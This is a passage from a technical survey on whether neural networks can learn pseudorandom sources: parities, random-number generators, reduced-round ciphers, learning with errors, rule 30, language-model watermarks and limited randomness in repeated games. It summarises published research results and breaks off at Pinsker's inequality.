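A model may need the intermediate steps only during training. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) considers a chain that gives the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, and so on. Once a simplified one-layer transformer has learned the whole chain, a curriculum removes the earliest steps one at a time. At each stage, the network has to compute a parity directly from the input that is one bit longer than the one it already computes. The paper proves that the network eventually gives the answer in a single step. A model that answers without visible reasoning may therefore still have learned from intermediate steps.

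Two recent papers study other kinds of training. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers can learn functions such as parities either from worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies reinforcement learning in which the model receives part of a worked solution. Its test task is a chain of parities on three bits each. One would not expect a model to learn this task directly from a number of examples roughly proportional to the chain's length.

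Natural data can also contain simple patterns that partly predict the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with simpler fully connected networks on noisy parities. The transformers' strong bias towards simple rules helped them when the data were noisy, but often kept them from learning a more complex feature when a shortcut was available. Easy patterns help a learner when they are steps towards the hard one, as in staircase functions, but can hinder it otherwise.

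### Does the loss oscillate around hard functions?

An informal conjecture attributes such failures to the shape of the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights. Around weights that encode a pseudorandom function, this landscape would be so jagged that gradient descent gets stuck or wanders for an exponentially long time.

The closest support comes from earlier work, cited in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), which found that the loss oscillates strongly near some of the key weights of transformers that compute parity. Those networks could represent parity, so the obstacle lay elsewhere. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives another construction that computes parities in a few layers.

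But jaggedness near the solution does not explain why training never reaches it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found no sign that local minima caused the failures in their experiments, and their theorem describes a loss landscape that is nearly the same for almost every target. A similar conclusion follows from the definition of a pseudorandom function. If the gradient at weights reached by efficient training differed noticeably from the gradient for random labels, anyone could distinguish the function from a random one by measuring the difference on fresh examples. The landscape must therefore carry almost no information about the key at any weights that efficient training can reach.

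The loss also cannot oscillate in every direction around a solution. If we multiply the output of a perfect network by a factor a, the squared error is (a − 1)², a smooth curve. The conjecture may hold near some solutions, but a nearly uninformative gradient elsewhere is a better-supported explanation of the failure. Training can reach weights that compute a long parity once the data include the intermediate results, which also suggests that the weights themselves are not the problem.

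### What the experiments imply for natural data

A network's failure to learn noiseless parities shows a limit of training on averages over examples. The source is not hard for every bounded learner, because Gaussian elimination succeeds on the same data.

The experiments also combine three conditions that often fail in natural data. The input bits lack the biases that make short parities easy, no pattern in fewer bits helps identify the hidden set, and the data omit the intermediate results. Success or failure on a parity therefore predicts little about a natural task until we know which of these conditions the task meets.

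Barak and colleagues leave open how far natural language and programming tasks contain parity-like searches. Some do, such as predicting the last digit of a payment card number, which depends on all the others through a sum modulo 10. A model trained only on lists of card numbers might never find the rule, but the internet also contains explanations of it and programs that compute it. Parity experiments cannot measure how many such dependencies appear in text without an explanation.

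The parity results are a reason to be cautious when interpreting a flat loss curve. The curve looks the same whether the network is slowly strengthening the right weights, the search is too large to finish, or the labels are truly random.

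## Neural networks trained on random-number generators and ciphers

Experimenters know the exact rules behind the random-number generators and ciphers they use. Some can be broken with school algebra, while others have never been broken, so experimenters can choose how close the training data comes to real pseudorandomness.

### Generators not built for security

A *linear congruential generator* computes each number from the one before:

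x_(t+1) = (a · x_t + c) mod m

A linear congruential generator computes each number x from the previous one as (ax + c) mod m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a start at 0, it produces 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and then repeats. The remainders after division by 4 cycle through 0, 3, 2, 1, even though the full sequence looks jumbled. When m is a power of two, the lowest k bits repeat after at most 2^k steps.

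Anyone who knows m can find a and c from three outputs of such a full-cycle generator. Here the first two differences between consecutive outputs are 3 and −1, and −1 equals 15 modulo 16. Each difference is a times the previous one, so 3a = 15 modulo 16 and a = 5.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many such sequences and tested them on values of a and c absent from the training data. With a fixed modulus m, the networks could predict the sequences for m up to 2^32. They had learned to factorize m and to represent numbers by digits, which let them exploit a weakness of these generators, the short cycles of the low digits. When m was also new, the network first estimated it from the sequence. The number of outputs the networks needed grew roughly as the fourth root of m, whereas the algebra needs only three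 outputs for any known m.

*Permuted congruential generators* hide this weakness. They run the same recurrence on a hidden state but output only some of its bits, after mixing and rotating them. One of them is the default generator in NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on about a million sequences from small versions of these generators, each sequence with its own a and c. With a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs, the networks predicted new sequences almost perfectly after 128 outputs. A network trained on four types of generator at once, without labels for the type, passed 90% accuracy after 512 outputs. Another network, given only the top bit of each number from an ordinary congruential generator, reached 95% accuracy by the 256th output.

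Inside the network, the 256 possible outputs clustered by how many zero bits they contain and how many separate runs those zeros form, counting the last bit as next to the first. Rotating the bits changes neither number, so the clusters match the scrambling step.

The networks needed about ½√m outputs to reach 90% accuracy, which is 128 for a modulus of m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22, the largest in the study. From m = 2^20 upwards, training from scratch stalled for the full 75,000 steps. Training succeeded when Tao and Barkeshli started from a network already trained on a smaller modulus, so, as with parities, an easier version of the problem provided an intermediate step that the full problem lacked.

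The best classical attack, published by Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage in 2020, recovers the hidden state of NumPy's full-size generator from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. It requires the multiplier a, which the transformers did not need. But NumPy's generator has m = 2^128, so a transformer would need 2^63 outputs if the square-root rule continued to hold. Every two extra bits of state double the number of outputs required, which makes the transformers' method exponential in the length of the state. A bounded learner could not use it on a full-size generator, even though the generator is insecure.

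### Weakened ciphers

A block cipher repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, and each extra round can make it much stronger. AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted traffic, has at least ten rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best attacks on reduced versions of AES at about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven.

In 2019, Aron Gohr trained the best-known neural network for this kind of task on Speck32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks, 64-bit keys and 22 rounds. According to *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026), the network receives two ciphertexts and classifies them by whether their plaintexts differ in a fixed pattern of bits (a "real" pair) or a random pattern (a "random" pair).

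This task comes from *differential cryptanalysis*, which predates neural attacks by decades. After a few rounds, a fixed difference between plaintexts makes some differences between ciphertexts more common than others, and a cryptanalyst can tabulate their frequencies. Gohr's networks classified about 93% of pairs correctly at five rounds, 79% at six, 62% at seven and 51% at eight, compared with about 91%, 76%, 59% and 51% for the full table of differences. Gohr used the networks to help recover keys in practice for 11 and 12 rounds, according to *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (2023). The best attack that Fluri and colleagues list reaches 14 rounds, but it needs about 2^60 operations, too many for anyone to have run it.

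According to *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022), Benamira and colleagues concluded in 2021 that Gohr's network closely approximates the table of differences and also learns something more. The network receives both ciphertexts, while the table records only the difference between them, and the individual values contain further clues about what happened in the last few rounds.

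The networks' advantage also holds against a stronger baseline. The 2023 study of Simeck32/64, a similar cipher with 32 rounds, computed the complete distribution of differences from one starting difference. Its networks still did better at nine and ten rounds, and they helped recover keys at up to 17 rounds.

All these networks had help from cryptanalysts, who knew that pairs with a fixed difference would leak information and looked for good starting differences. *Improved (Related-key) Differential-based Neural Distinguishers for SIMON and SIMECK Block Ciphers* (2022) also built knowledge of differential cryptanalysis into the training data. A network trained only on a stream of unrelated encrypted messages would not have these pairs. Even with them, Gohr's network was only slightly better than guessing when Speck was reduced to eight of its 22 rounds.

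### Learning with errors

Learning with errors, which involves noisy equations modulo q, is a stronger target because standard public-key encryption relies on a version of it. When q = 2, it becomes noisy parity.

In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the noisy right-hand side of an equation from its coefficients, using the same secret for every equation. If the predictions beat chance, the trained network contains usable information about the secret. *NoMod* (2025) reports that the method needed millions of examples and was limited in practice to secrets with at most 128 entries, with at most four 1s and the rest 0s.

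There are only about 11 million such secrets, so an ordinary program could try them all. Wenger, Chen and colleagues did not claim that SALSA was faster than existing attacks or that it threatened real systems, but they reported that it handled smaller moduli than a published lattice attack, for example an 8-bit modulus instead of a 10-bit one when the secret had 90 entries.

PICANTE, a later version from 2023, went further and recovered secrets with 350 entries, about 35 of them equal to 1. There are more than 10^48 such secrets, too many to search exhaustively. But PICANTE first processes the equations with lattice reduction, a classical technique that makes their coefficients smaller, so its success is only partly due to the transformer. *SALSA VERDE* (Li et al., 2023) extended the approach to more kinds of sparse, small secrets.

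Restricting the task to such secrets makes it much easier. If every sum stayed below q, taking the remainder would change nothing, and ordinary linear regression would find the secret. Small coefficients and a mostly zero secret keep many sums below q, so the problem is almost linear.

*TAPAS* (2025) provides ready-made datasets for this research, along with baseline results for SALSA and for an attack called Cool and Cruel. The tests use secrets that both attacks were already known to be able to recover, so the results don't measure the attacks' limits.

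In 2024, Wenger, Saxena and colleagues compared several attacks on equations with the parameters of Kyber, the scheme behind the encryption standard ML-KEM. SALSA and Cool and Cruel recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours, while a standard lattice attack recovered none in more than 1,100 hours. However, Cool and Cruel guesses the few hard positions and finds the others statistically, so a transformer is not essential. A real Kyber key of the smallest size has around 350 nonzero entries out of 512, far more than either attack can handle.

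### The same function forwards and backwards

In the experiments so far, the hidden part of the source was a key or an internal state. Finzi and colleagues changed only the order in which the data appeared, with nothing hidden.

They used a cellular automaton called rule 30. It consists of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, arranged in a ring. At every step, a cell's new value is

left neighbour XOR (own value OR right neighbour)

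where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Finzi and colleagues let random rows of n cells run for eight steps and trained transformers on the starting row and the final row together. In one version the starting row came first, and in the other the final row did.

The order makes no difference to a predictor with unlimited computing power, because the starting row contains n random bits and determines everything else. The entropy of the pair is therefore n bits, which is the minimum expected loss. The transformers reached this minimum when the starting row came first, but their loss stayed above it across the row lengths tested when the order was reversed.

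Finzi and colleagues also prove that such a gap exists for any *one-way permutation*, a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output. Every efficient predictor needs more bits in total for the reverse order than the forward order requires, and the excess eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

The experiment illustrates this theorem but does not confirm it, because eight steps of rule 30 are easy to undo. If we know a row and guess two neighbouring cells of the row before it, the rule determines the next cell to the left, then the one after that, and so on around the ring. The two cells have only four possible combinations of values, so each row has at most four predecessors. Going back eight steps therefore produces at most 4^8 = 65,536 candidates, which a laptop can check quickly. Rule 30 is known as hard to reverse mainly because of a different task, in which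 an observer sees a single cell over time instead of the whole row. The gap therefore resembles the failure on noiseless parities, where the training method was the obstacle and another efficient algorithm would have succeeded.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion in the forward direction. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps. For rule 30, the models predicted the final row no better than chance, yet a few lines of code can compute it with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. The models had to give the answer directly, without writing down the rows in between.

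In a third experiment, the models had to predict the state of 32 cells after only four steps, with h of the starting cells missing from the input. The loss eventually fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. This would be expected if the network was in effect trying every combination of values for the missing cells.

Order also affected loss on records of human chess games. Models given the moves followed by the final board position reached a lower total loss than models given the same games with the position first. Playing through a list of moves is easier than inferring the moves from the final position. Nobody designed chess notation to be one-way, and Finzi and colleagues do not claim a cryptographic gap here.

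### What frontier systems achieved in 2026

The language models that now attack cryptography read a scheme's description and source code, run experiments and write an attack program, much as a human cryptanalyst would. Unlike networks trained on a scheme's output, they do not have to infer the rule from that output.

Some of the flaws found with neural networks are in implementations, the code that carries out an algorithm. Correcting the code removes such a flaw and leaves the algorithm, which cryptographers call the primitive, as secure as before. An attack on the primitive itself affects every correct implementation, and only this kind of attack can undermine the assumptions behind the hardness theorems.

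Fluri and colleagues tested five models on 191 tasks, mostly taken from U.S. standards competitions. An attack counted only if it worked against a fresh secret. The models broke 32 to 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack, they broke 6 to 12 at full strength and 24 to 61 of the deliberately weakened versions.

These totals mix different kinds of flaw. Two models independently found a design weakness that allows full key recovery in SpoC, an encryption scheme that did not become a standard. Apparently nobody had reported this weakness before. For the schemes LIMA and DAGS, the models exploited gaps in the specification that had left the implementation insecure. Weakening the schemes also accidentally introduced flaws into some versions, and the models used those too.

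Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described several attacks on cryptographic primitives. Claude models had previously found errors in the code of major cryptographic libraries, but the new attacks target the algorithms themselves.

| Target | Version attacked | Earlier best attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | Smallest size, HAWK-256 | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
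| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Also needed 2^105 chosen plaintexts | 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 plaintext pairs, 2^86 operations | Fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 plaintext pairs, 2^90 decryptions | Practical key recovery |

In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green independently assesses the first two results. He considers the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it that month. The attack still takes exponential time, so larger keys would restore HAWK's security, but they would also remove the efficiency that made it attractive. Green calls the AES result a modest improvement on work from 2013. The AES attack would need 2^89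 cipher operations, too many for anyone to run, and its exact speed rests on theoretical analysis.

Green also expects AI to make less progress against ciphers like AES than against public-key schemes. Designers can make a cipher as messy as they like. A public-key scheme needs enough mathematical structure to let the owner of the secret reverse the computation, and an attacker may be able to exploit that structure. The learning theorems also differ in how much structure they rely on. Pseudorandom functions can in principle be built from any one-way function, whereas the results on simple formulas and halfspaces depend on structured problems such as factoring and learning with errors.

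On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers after two weeks of online speculation that an AI system had secretly broken standard encryption. One paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, these problems include variants of learning with errors that have extra algebraic structure. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a review group of outside cryptographers estimated that an attack on even the weakest version of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 operations. The group found no new attack for conventional computers, and no quantum improvement against encryption based on less structured lattices. Human mathematicians had not yet independently checked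 the proofs.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the work lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. The hardness results for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs use the plain form of learning with errors, which lacks the extra structure, so they remain unaffected as of early December 2026.

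### Looking random and being pseudorandom

Permuted congruential generators pass BigCrush, a demanding collection of statistical tests, with a state of only 49 bits. But a cryptographic pseudorandom generator must pass every efficient test, including ones nobody has written yet. The attack on NumPy's generator shows how much weaker a property passing BigCrush is.

This makes it hard to interpret a network's failure. Nobody has reported a network that can tell the output of full-strength AES from random bits, as the conjectures predict. But a weak learner would also fail, and the models that learned nothing from 48 steps of rule 30 failed on a function that any programmer can compute. The better evidence for AES is that experts who know every detail of its design have attacked it for over 25 years, now with the help of AI, and can still only speed up an infeasible attack on seven rounds by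 a constant factor.

It is no easier to tell what the successes imply about natural data. The transformers that predicted congruential generators trained on a million sequences from closely related generators, and for the larger moduli they started with easier versions. Gohr's networks trained on pairs of messages chosen to expose a weakness. An economist trying to predict a recession has one history of each economy, no simplified version to train a network on, and usually no way to rerun the economy with one input changed. A network could therefore fail on such data even if the underlying process were no more secure than NumPy's generator.

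## Hard instances inside ordinary data: ciphertext, hashes and strategic agents

The ciphers and generators in these experiments also run on phones and web servers, and some of their output ends up in the same corpora as novels and news reports. The embedding view builds an argument on this:

1. Ordinary corpora record the output of cryptographic programs, and also the choices of people and firms who gain by being unpredictable.
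2. A learner that predicted the output better than chance would break the program, and one that predicted the choices could exploit whoever made them.
3. Ordinary data therefore contain passages that no bounded learner can predict well, although a predictor with unlimited computing time could.

The first premise is easy to confirm for cryptographic output. Software projects label each saved version with a hash, and lists of required libraries often include a hash for every download. Messages on technical mailing lists sometimes end with a digital signature, and web pages contain public keys and Bitcoin addresses. Nobody created these strings for a hardness proof, so proponents of the artifact view cannot dismiss them as inventions of theorists.

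There seems to be no published count of the ciphertext, hashes and keys in a corpus, so their share is unclear. Filtering also removes many of them. The filter for C4, a widely used web corpus, kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark, which excludes most hashes and keys. Collections of source code probably contain more.

### Noise and hardness

An unpredictable string supports the argument only if unlimited computing time would make it more predictable. Otherwise it is ordinary noise, like a coin toss, and only raises the entropy floor. Cryptographic strings differ in this respect:

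| Passage in a document | Predictor with unlimited time | Known efficient predictors |
|---|---|---|
| A key made of fresh random bits | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| A file followed by its hash | Computes the hash | Compute the hash |
| A hash followed by its file | Rules out nearly all possible files | Can use the hash only if there are few possible files |
| The product of two large primes, followed by the primes | Factors the product | Cannot predict the first half of one prime, but can compute the rest |
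| A long encrypted message | Finds the key | No better than chance |

How well an efficient predictor can do on a file and its hash depends on which comes first. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Its program is public and has no key, so a predictor that has seen the file can compute the hash. If the hash comes first and the file has 1,000 bits of entropy, the entropy floor for the pair is still 1,000 bits, because the file determines the hash. But if SHA-256 works as intended, an efficient predictor needs 256 bits for the hash, which looks random, and another 1,000 bits for the file, because it cannot use the hash to narrow down the possibilities. Its excess over the floor is 256 bits. If the file is only a phone number, the predictor can recover it by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

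A list of products followed by their prime factors is similar. If each prime has 1,024 bits, the product determines both primes, but no known efficient method can find them on an ordinary computer. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that an efficient algorithm can factor such a product given the leading half of one prime. An efficient predictor therefore has to guess only about 512 bits of the first prime and can compute the rest. Many lists on real web pages are easier still, because textbooks use small primes, and a model can memorize famous large products along with their factors.

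This case also shows that the second premise is too strong. It holds for the output of a secure generator, but the difficulty of factoring rules out only a very low total loss, so some individual digits of a prime could still be predictable. A predictor with a total loss of 20 bits on a prime would give the right prime a probability of about one in a million, and about a million random draws from its forecast would probably factor the product.

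For encrypted messages, the gap between a predictor with unlimited compute and an efficient one depends on how redundant the message is. Suppose a program uses a 256-bit key to encrypt English text stored at 8 bits per character, of which only 1.5 are entropy. The other 6.5 bits are redundant, so after about 256/6.5 ≈ 40 characters only one key is likely to give readable English. From then on, the unlimited predictor needs 1.5 bits per character and the efficient one needs 8. Many encryption programs compress the message first, which removes most of the redundancy and therefore most of the gap.

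### Text that a program sampled

Unlike hashes and ciphertext, text from a language model looks ordinary, but it can contain a similar gap between what unlimited and efficient predictors can achieve. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, and a program picks one using a pseudorandom number generator. Suppose the generator has a 128-bit seed and each token has one bit of entropy under the model. After somewhat more than 128 tokens, only one seed is likely to fit the text, so a predictor that knows the model and has unlimited computing power could predict the rest exactly. If the generator is secure, an efficient predictor can do no better than use the model's own probabilities, which gives an average loss of one bit per token. In practice, the gap is often smaller or absent because people edit the text and many sampling programs use insecure generators.

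A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with a secret key recognize a model's text. Unlike a fresh seed, the key stays the same across many documents, so there is a lasting pattern to learn. In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a watermark that is undetectable without the key if one-way functions exist. Once a text contains enough randomness, the program feeds part of that text and the key into a pseudorandom function, then uses the outputs instead of random numbers to pick later tokens.

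No computationally bounded learner can use the watermark's pattern, however much of the text it reads. If a student model learned to predict the watermarked text noticeably better than the original model's probabilities do, anyone could detect the watermark by comparing the two losses.

Watermarked text is likely to become more common. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that future Claude models will produce it and that several other major providers are making the same change to comply with the EU's AI Act. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic will apply the watermark worldwide. According to the Free Press Journal, a secret key influences Claude's choice when it has several equally natural ways to complete a sentence. Anthropic says readers will not notice a difference, but a network trained on large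 amounts of the text might still learn the pattern.

### What students learn from weaker watermarks

Language models can learn some watermarks from examples. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three types. In the simplest, a keyed hash of the previous k tokens divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds a number δ to the model's score for every green token before converting the scores to probabilities. If all tokens were equally likely before this step, δ = 2 would raise the green share from 25% to 71%. The effect is smaller in real text, where the model is often nearly certain of the next token.

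In one experiment, Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to generate 640,000 watermarked samples of 256 tokens, then trained a second copy of the model, the student, on them. They also trained a student directly on the watermarked probabilities. With both methods, students learned the watermarks that distorted the text more strongly. The watermark test typically gave a p-value below 0.0001 on the students' text, compared with 0.5 on unmarked text. Subtler watermarks took more examples to learn and were harder to detect in the students' text. Further training on normal text removed the students' ability to watermark.

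This is consistent with the theorem about pseudorandom functions, which guarantees that the function's value is unpredictable only on inputs the learner has not seen. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so with k = 1 there are 32,000 pairs of lists. The training text contained about 164 million tokens, or about 5,000 for each pair on average, so the student can learn which words tend to follow which without knowing the key. With k = 2 there are about a billion pairs, so most of them affect no training example. Gu and colleagues found that the watermark was harder to learn for k = 2. Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid the weakness by waiting for enough randomness that the same input almost never occurs twice.

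Later experiments also found that weaker watermarks pass to students. *TextSeal* (2026) trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on solutions to math problems, and all three watermarks it tested were detectable in the students. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes the inherited bias as specific to the key, citing work from 2024. One common test for the bias feeds watermarked text to the student and counts how many of its predictions are green. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that this test can flag a model that wasn't trained on watermarked text. Such a model might copy green phrases from the prompt or share the original model's preferences. Gu and colleagues avoided watermarked prompts by testing the students' responses to ordinary news text.

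### Unpredictability as a strategy

People and firms can also have reasons to be unpredictable. The simplest model is *matching pennies*, in which two players each show heads or tails. Rowena wins a point from Colin if the coins match and loses one to him if they differ. If Colin shows heads 60% of the time, Rowena can win an average of 0.2 points per round by always showing heads. The game's only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone) is for both to toss fair coins.

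In a game of n rounds, each player therefore needs n random bits. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) asked what happens if the players have fewer. If Colin has 900 random bits for 1,000 rounds, he can play in at most 2^900 ways, and Rowena can in principle list them all. In each round, she keeps those that fit his moves so far and plays the move that comes next in most of them.

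If a share p of the remaining possibilities agree on Colin's next move, Rowena wins 2p − 1 points on average. His move also gives her information about his random bits by ruling out every possibility that implied the other move. For p = 3/4, she gains an average of 0.5 points and about 0.81 bits of information. Budinich and Fortnow prove that the expected points and bits add up to at least 1 per round. Over 1,000 rounds the total is at least 1,000, but she can learn at most 900 bits, so she wins at least 100 points on average. If Colin stretched a 256-bit key over a million rounds, she would win more than 99.9% of them on average.

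Rowena's method takes exponential time. If both players are limited to polynomial time and one-way functions exist, Colin can stretch a short seed with a pseudorandom generator, and Rowena cannot gain a noticeable advantage. About 1,000 random bits could then be enough for a million rounds. Budinich and Fortnow prove that such equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than a negligible amount, exist only if one-way functions exist.

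Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend the second half of this result to other two-player zero-sum games, provided neither player has a single move that is always at least as good as the others. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient opponent can gain from any player whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds, though the guaranteed gain may be tiny. In the proof, Rowena plays safely until she has learned enough about Colin's secret, then exploits it in a single round. Hubáček and colleagues leave open how much an efficient player could win in total.

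They also show that players need much less randomness when they have something to gain from each other. In one of their games, both players earn 3 points per round by cooperating. A player who stops cooperating gets 6 points once, but the other player can then punish them in every later round. Both do best to cooperate until the last round and toss a coin only then. Most writing is closer to this game than to matching pennies, because writers usually want readers to understand them. The strategic part of the embedding argument therefore applies mainly to records of conflict and competition.

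### Learning to impersonate

Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate* (2006) studies a more general version of Rowena's problem. Alice and Bob share a secret, which Bob's program uses when it sends messages. Eve knows the program and can read the messages, but she doesn't know the secret. She wants to predict Bob's next message as well as Alice could. Bob may also use fresh random bits and change his hidden state from one message to the next.

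With unlimited computing time, Eve succeeds for the same reason that Rowena does. If nearly all the secrets that fit the messages so far lead to almost the same forecast, Eve can use that forecast. Otherwise, she will learn something about the secret from Bob's next message. The secret has only b bits, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Naor and Rothblum show that she needs at most about b/(ε²δ²) messages to get within ε of the right forecast with probability 1 − δ.

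An efficient Eve can always succeed if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Naor and Rothblum thought Eve would need to know Bob's program to decide when to make her forecast, because Bob could send many messages unrelated to the secret before starting to use it. Hirahara and Nanashima later disproved this with a universal learner that does not need the program and can pick a random moment to forecast.

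### People, markets, fraud and prey

People are poor at producing random sequences, as Hubáček and colleagues note. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built a machine that played matching pennies against his colleagues. It looked for simple habits, such as repeating a move after a win, and won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds. Professionals do better when the stakes are high. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders found that leading tennis players won about equally often whichever side they served to, as game theory requires, but switched sides too often for a random sequence. Human choices therefore tend to contain simple correlations that learners can use.

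An agent can be perfectly unpredictable without being a hard source, because unpredictability helps in the game whatever produces it. Some moths fly erratically when they hear a hunting bat. If their turns come from noise in the nervous system, unlimited computing power would not help predict them. The turns would be hard to predict in the cryptographic sense only if a short hidden state determined a long sequence of them and no efficient observer could work out that state. Nobody has shown this for any animal.

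Market prices, by contrast, are hard to predict because traders act on their predictions. If traders can foresee a rise, they buy immediately, and the price rises before anyone else can profit. Competition removes the patterns that current traders can find and afford to exploit, but a better learner might still find others. Some patterns also survive because traders can't tell from them whether to buy or sell. For example, large price changes tend to follow other large changes, but their direction is hard to predict.

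Fraudsters need to resemble honest customers, which is different from acting randomly. They also need to move money to somewhere they can collect it, and this leaves patterns. When banks learn to detect one method, fraudsters switch to another. Old data then become a poor guide to new fraud because the fraudsters' behavior has changed, not because it was cryptographically hard to learn.

The argument is stronger when agents let software choose for them. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program to randomize the locations of police checkpoints. If such a program draws its choices from a secure generator with a short seed, a long record of the checkpoints meets the exact definition of a hard source. No efficient observer could use the record to predict the next checkpoint, although an observer with unlimited computing power could do so by working out the seed.

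### Does the hard part stay separate?

The main objection to the embedding argument is that the hard content is a small part of the data and easy to separate from the rest. A model that recognizes a hash can assign equal probability to each of the 16 hexadecimal digits. The digits then add a constant to the average loss but do not affect what the model can learn about anything else.

This is right for most hashes and keys, because nothing else in the document depends on their digits. It is less convincing when a hidden cause has visible effects. Suppose an investment fund sends a broker an encrypted order to buy or sell shares, and the data contain the ciphertext and the later share price. Buy and sell orders are equally common, and nine times in ten the price rises after a buy order or falls after a sell order. An unlimited predictor could decrypt the order and predict the direction of the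 price with a loss of 0.47 bits. A bounded predictor with only the ciphertext has a loss of one bit. So the encryption also limits prediction of the price, which looks ordinary and which people want to predict.

This is a hard instance only if the data include the encrypted order. If they contain only prices, the missing order is ordinary uncertainty, which more computing power cannot reduce. The ciphertext must also determine the order, at least when combined with other recorded data. This is often true of internet traffic, because the public values that two computers exchange at the start of a connection usually determine the key. But few corpora record encrypted traffic together with its consequences. Encryption also leaves the length and timing of messages visible, and these may be enough to predict some of the effects.

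The objection still partly holds even with the right data. If the encryption is secure, no efficient test can distinguish an encrypted order from an encrypted blank message of the same length, even with the later price available. A bounded learner therefore cannot tell whether the ciphertext is related to the price. The best it can do is ignore the ciphertext, which is easy to learn. The learner misses a valuable forecast, but the hidden order does not make the rest of the data harder to learn.

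In online poker, the hidden cause is the seed of the generator that shuffles the cards, and it affects nearly everything in the record because the cards influence the bets and the results. In 1999, software security researchers found that one poker program chose its seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight. This allowed only 86.4 million shuffles, out of about 8 × 10^67 possible orders of a deck. After seeing a few cards, the researchers could work out the rest. A secure generator with a long random seed would have prevented this. The game records would still have a short hidden cause, but for a bounded learner they would be as easy or hard to learn as records of games with a fairly shuffled deck.

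### Images and physical measurements

The embedding argument applies much less to images. Photographs occasionally contain QR codes and screens full of ciphertext, but these are easy to separate from the rest. Much of the noise in a photograph comes from the random arrival of light, which no model could predict. But programs that generate images often use pseudorandom numbers for textures and lighting, so the apparent noise in these images, like that in text from language models, can come from a short hidden seed.

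Simulated physical data have the same property, and weak random number generators can distort them. In 1992, Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong simulated a simple model of a magnet whose properties physicists knew exactly. A generator thought to be good gave wrong answers because its numbers were subtly correlated. A cryptographically secure generator would not have caused an error that an efficient simulation could reveal.

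In measurements of nature, no agent tries to hide anything, so the strategic premise does not apply. Weather is hard to predict because small differences in the atmosphere grow until they affect the forecast, and instruments cannot measure all of them. More computing power cannot recover this missing information, so the unpredictability of weather cannot replace the strategic premise. To extend the embedding argument to such data, someone would have to find a natural process that an unlimited predictor could forecast well from its recorded effects, but no efficient predictor could.

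If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can predict every physical system from partial measurements, even with complete knowledge of the laws of physics. A processor that encrypts data is a physical system, and a record of the voltages on its output wires contains the ciphertext. This does not make it harder to predict the motion of a planet or the temperature of a lake.

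## What a low loss establishes about the source

People who train a model on text, images or sensor readings rarely know which parts of the data come from processes like a cipher. They can measure the model's loss on fresh data. They could learn a lot about the source from a loss close to the entropy floor, but they usually don't know what the floor is.

### What follows from a small excess

Suppose we know that a model's loss is close to the floor. Its KL divergence from the source is then small, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the *statistical distance* between them. That distance is half the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the differences between the two probabilities. It equals the largest advantage that any test could have in telling the two apart, even with unlimited computing time. In the form that Fortnow uses,

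distance ≤ √(KL/2)

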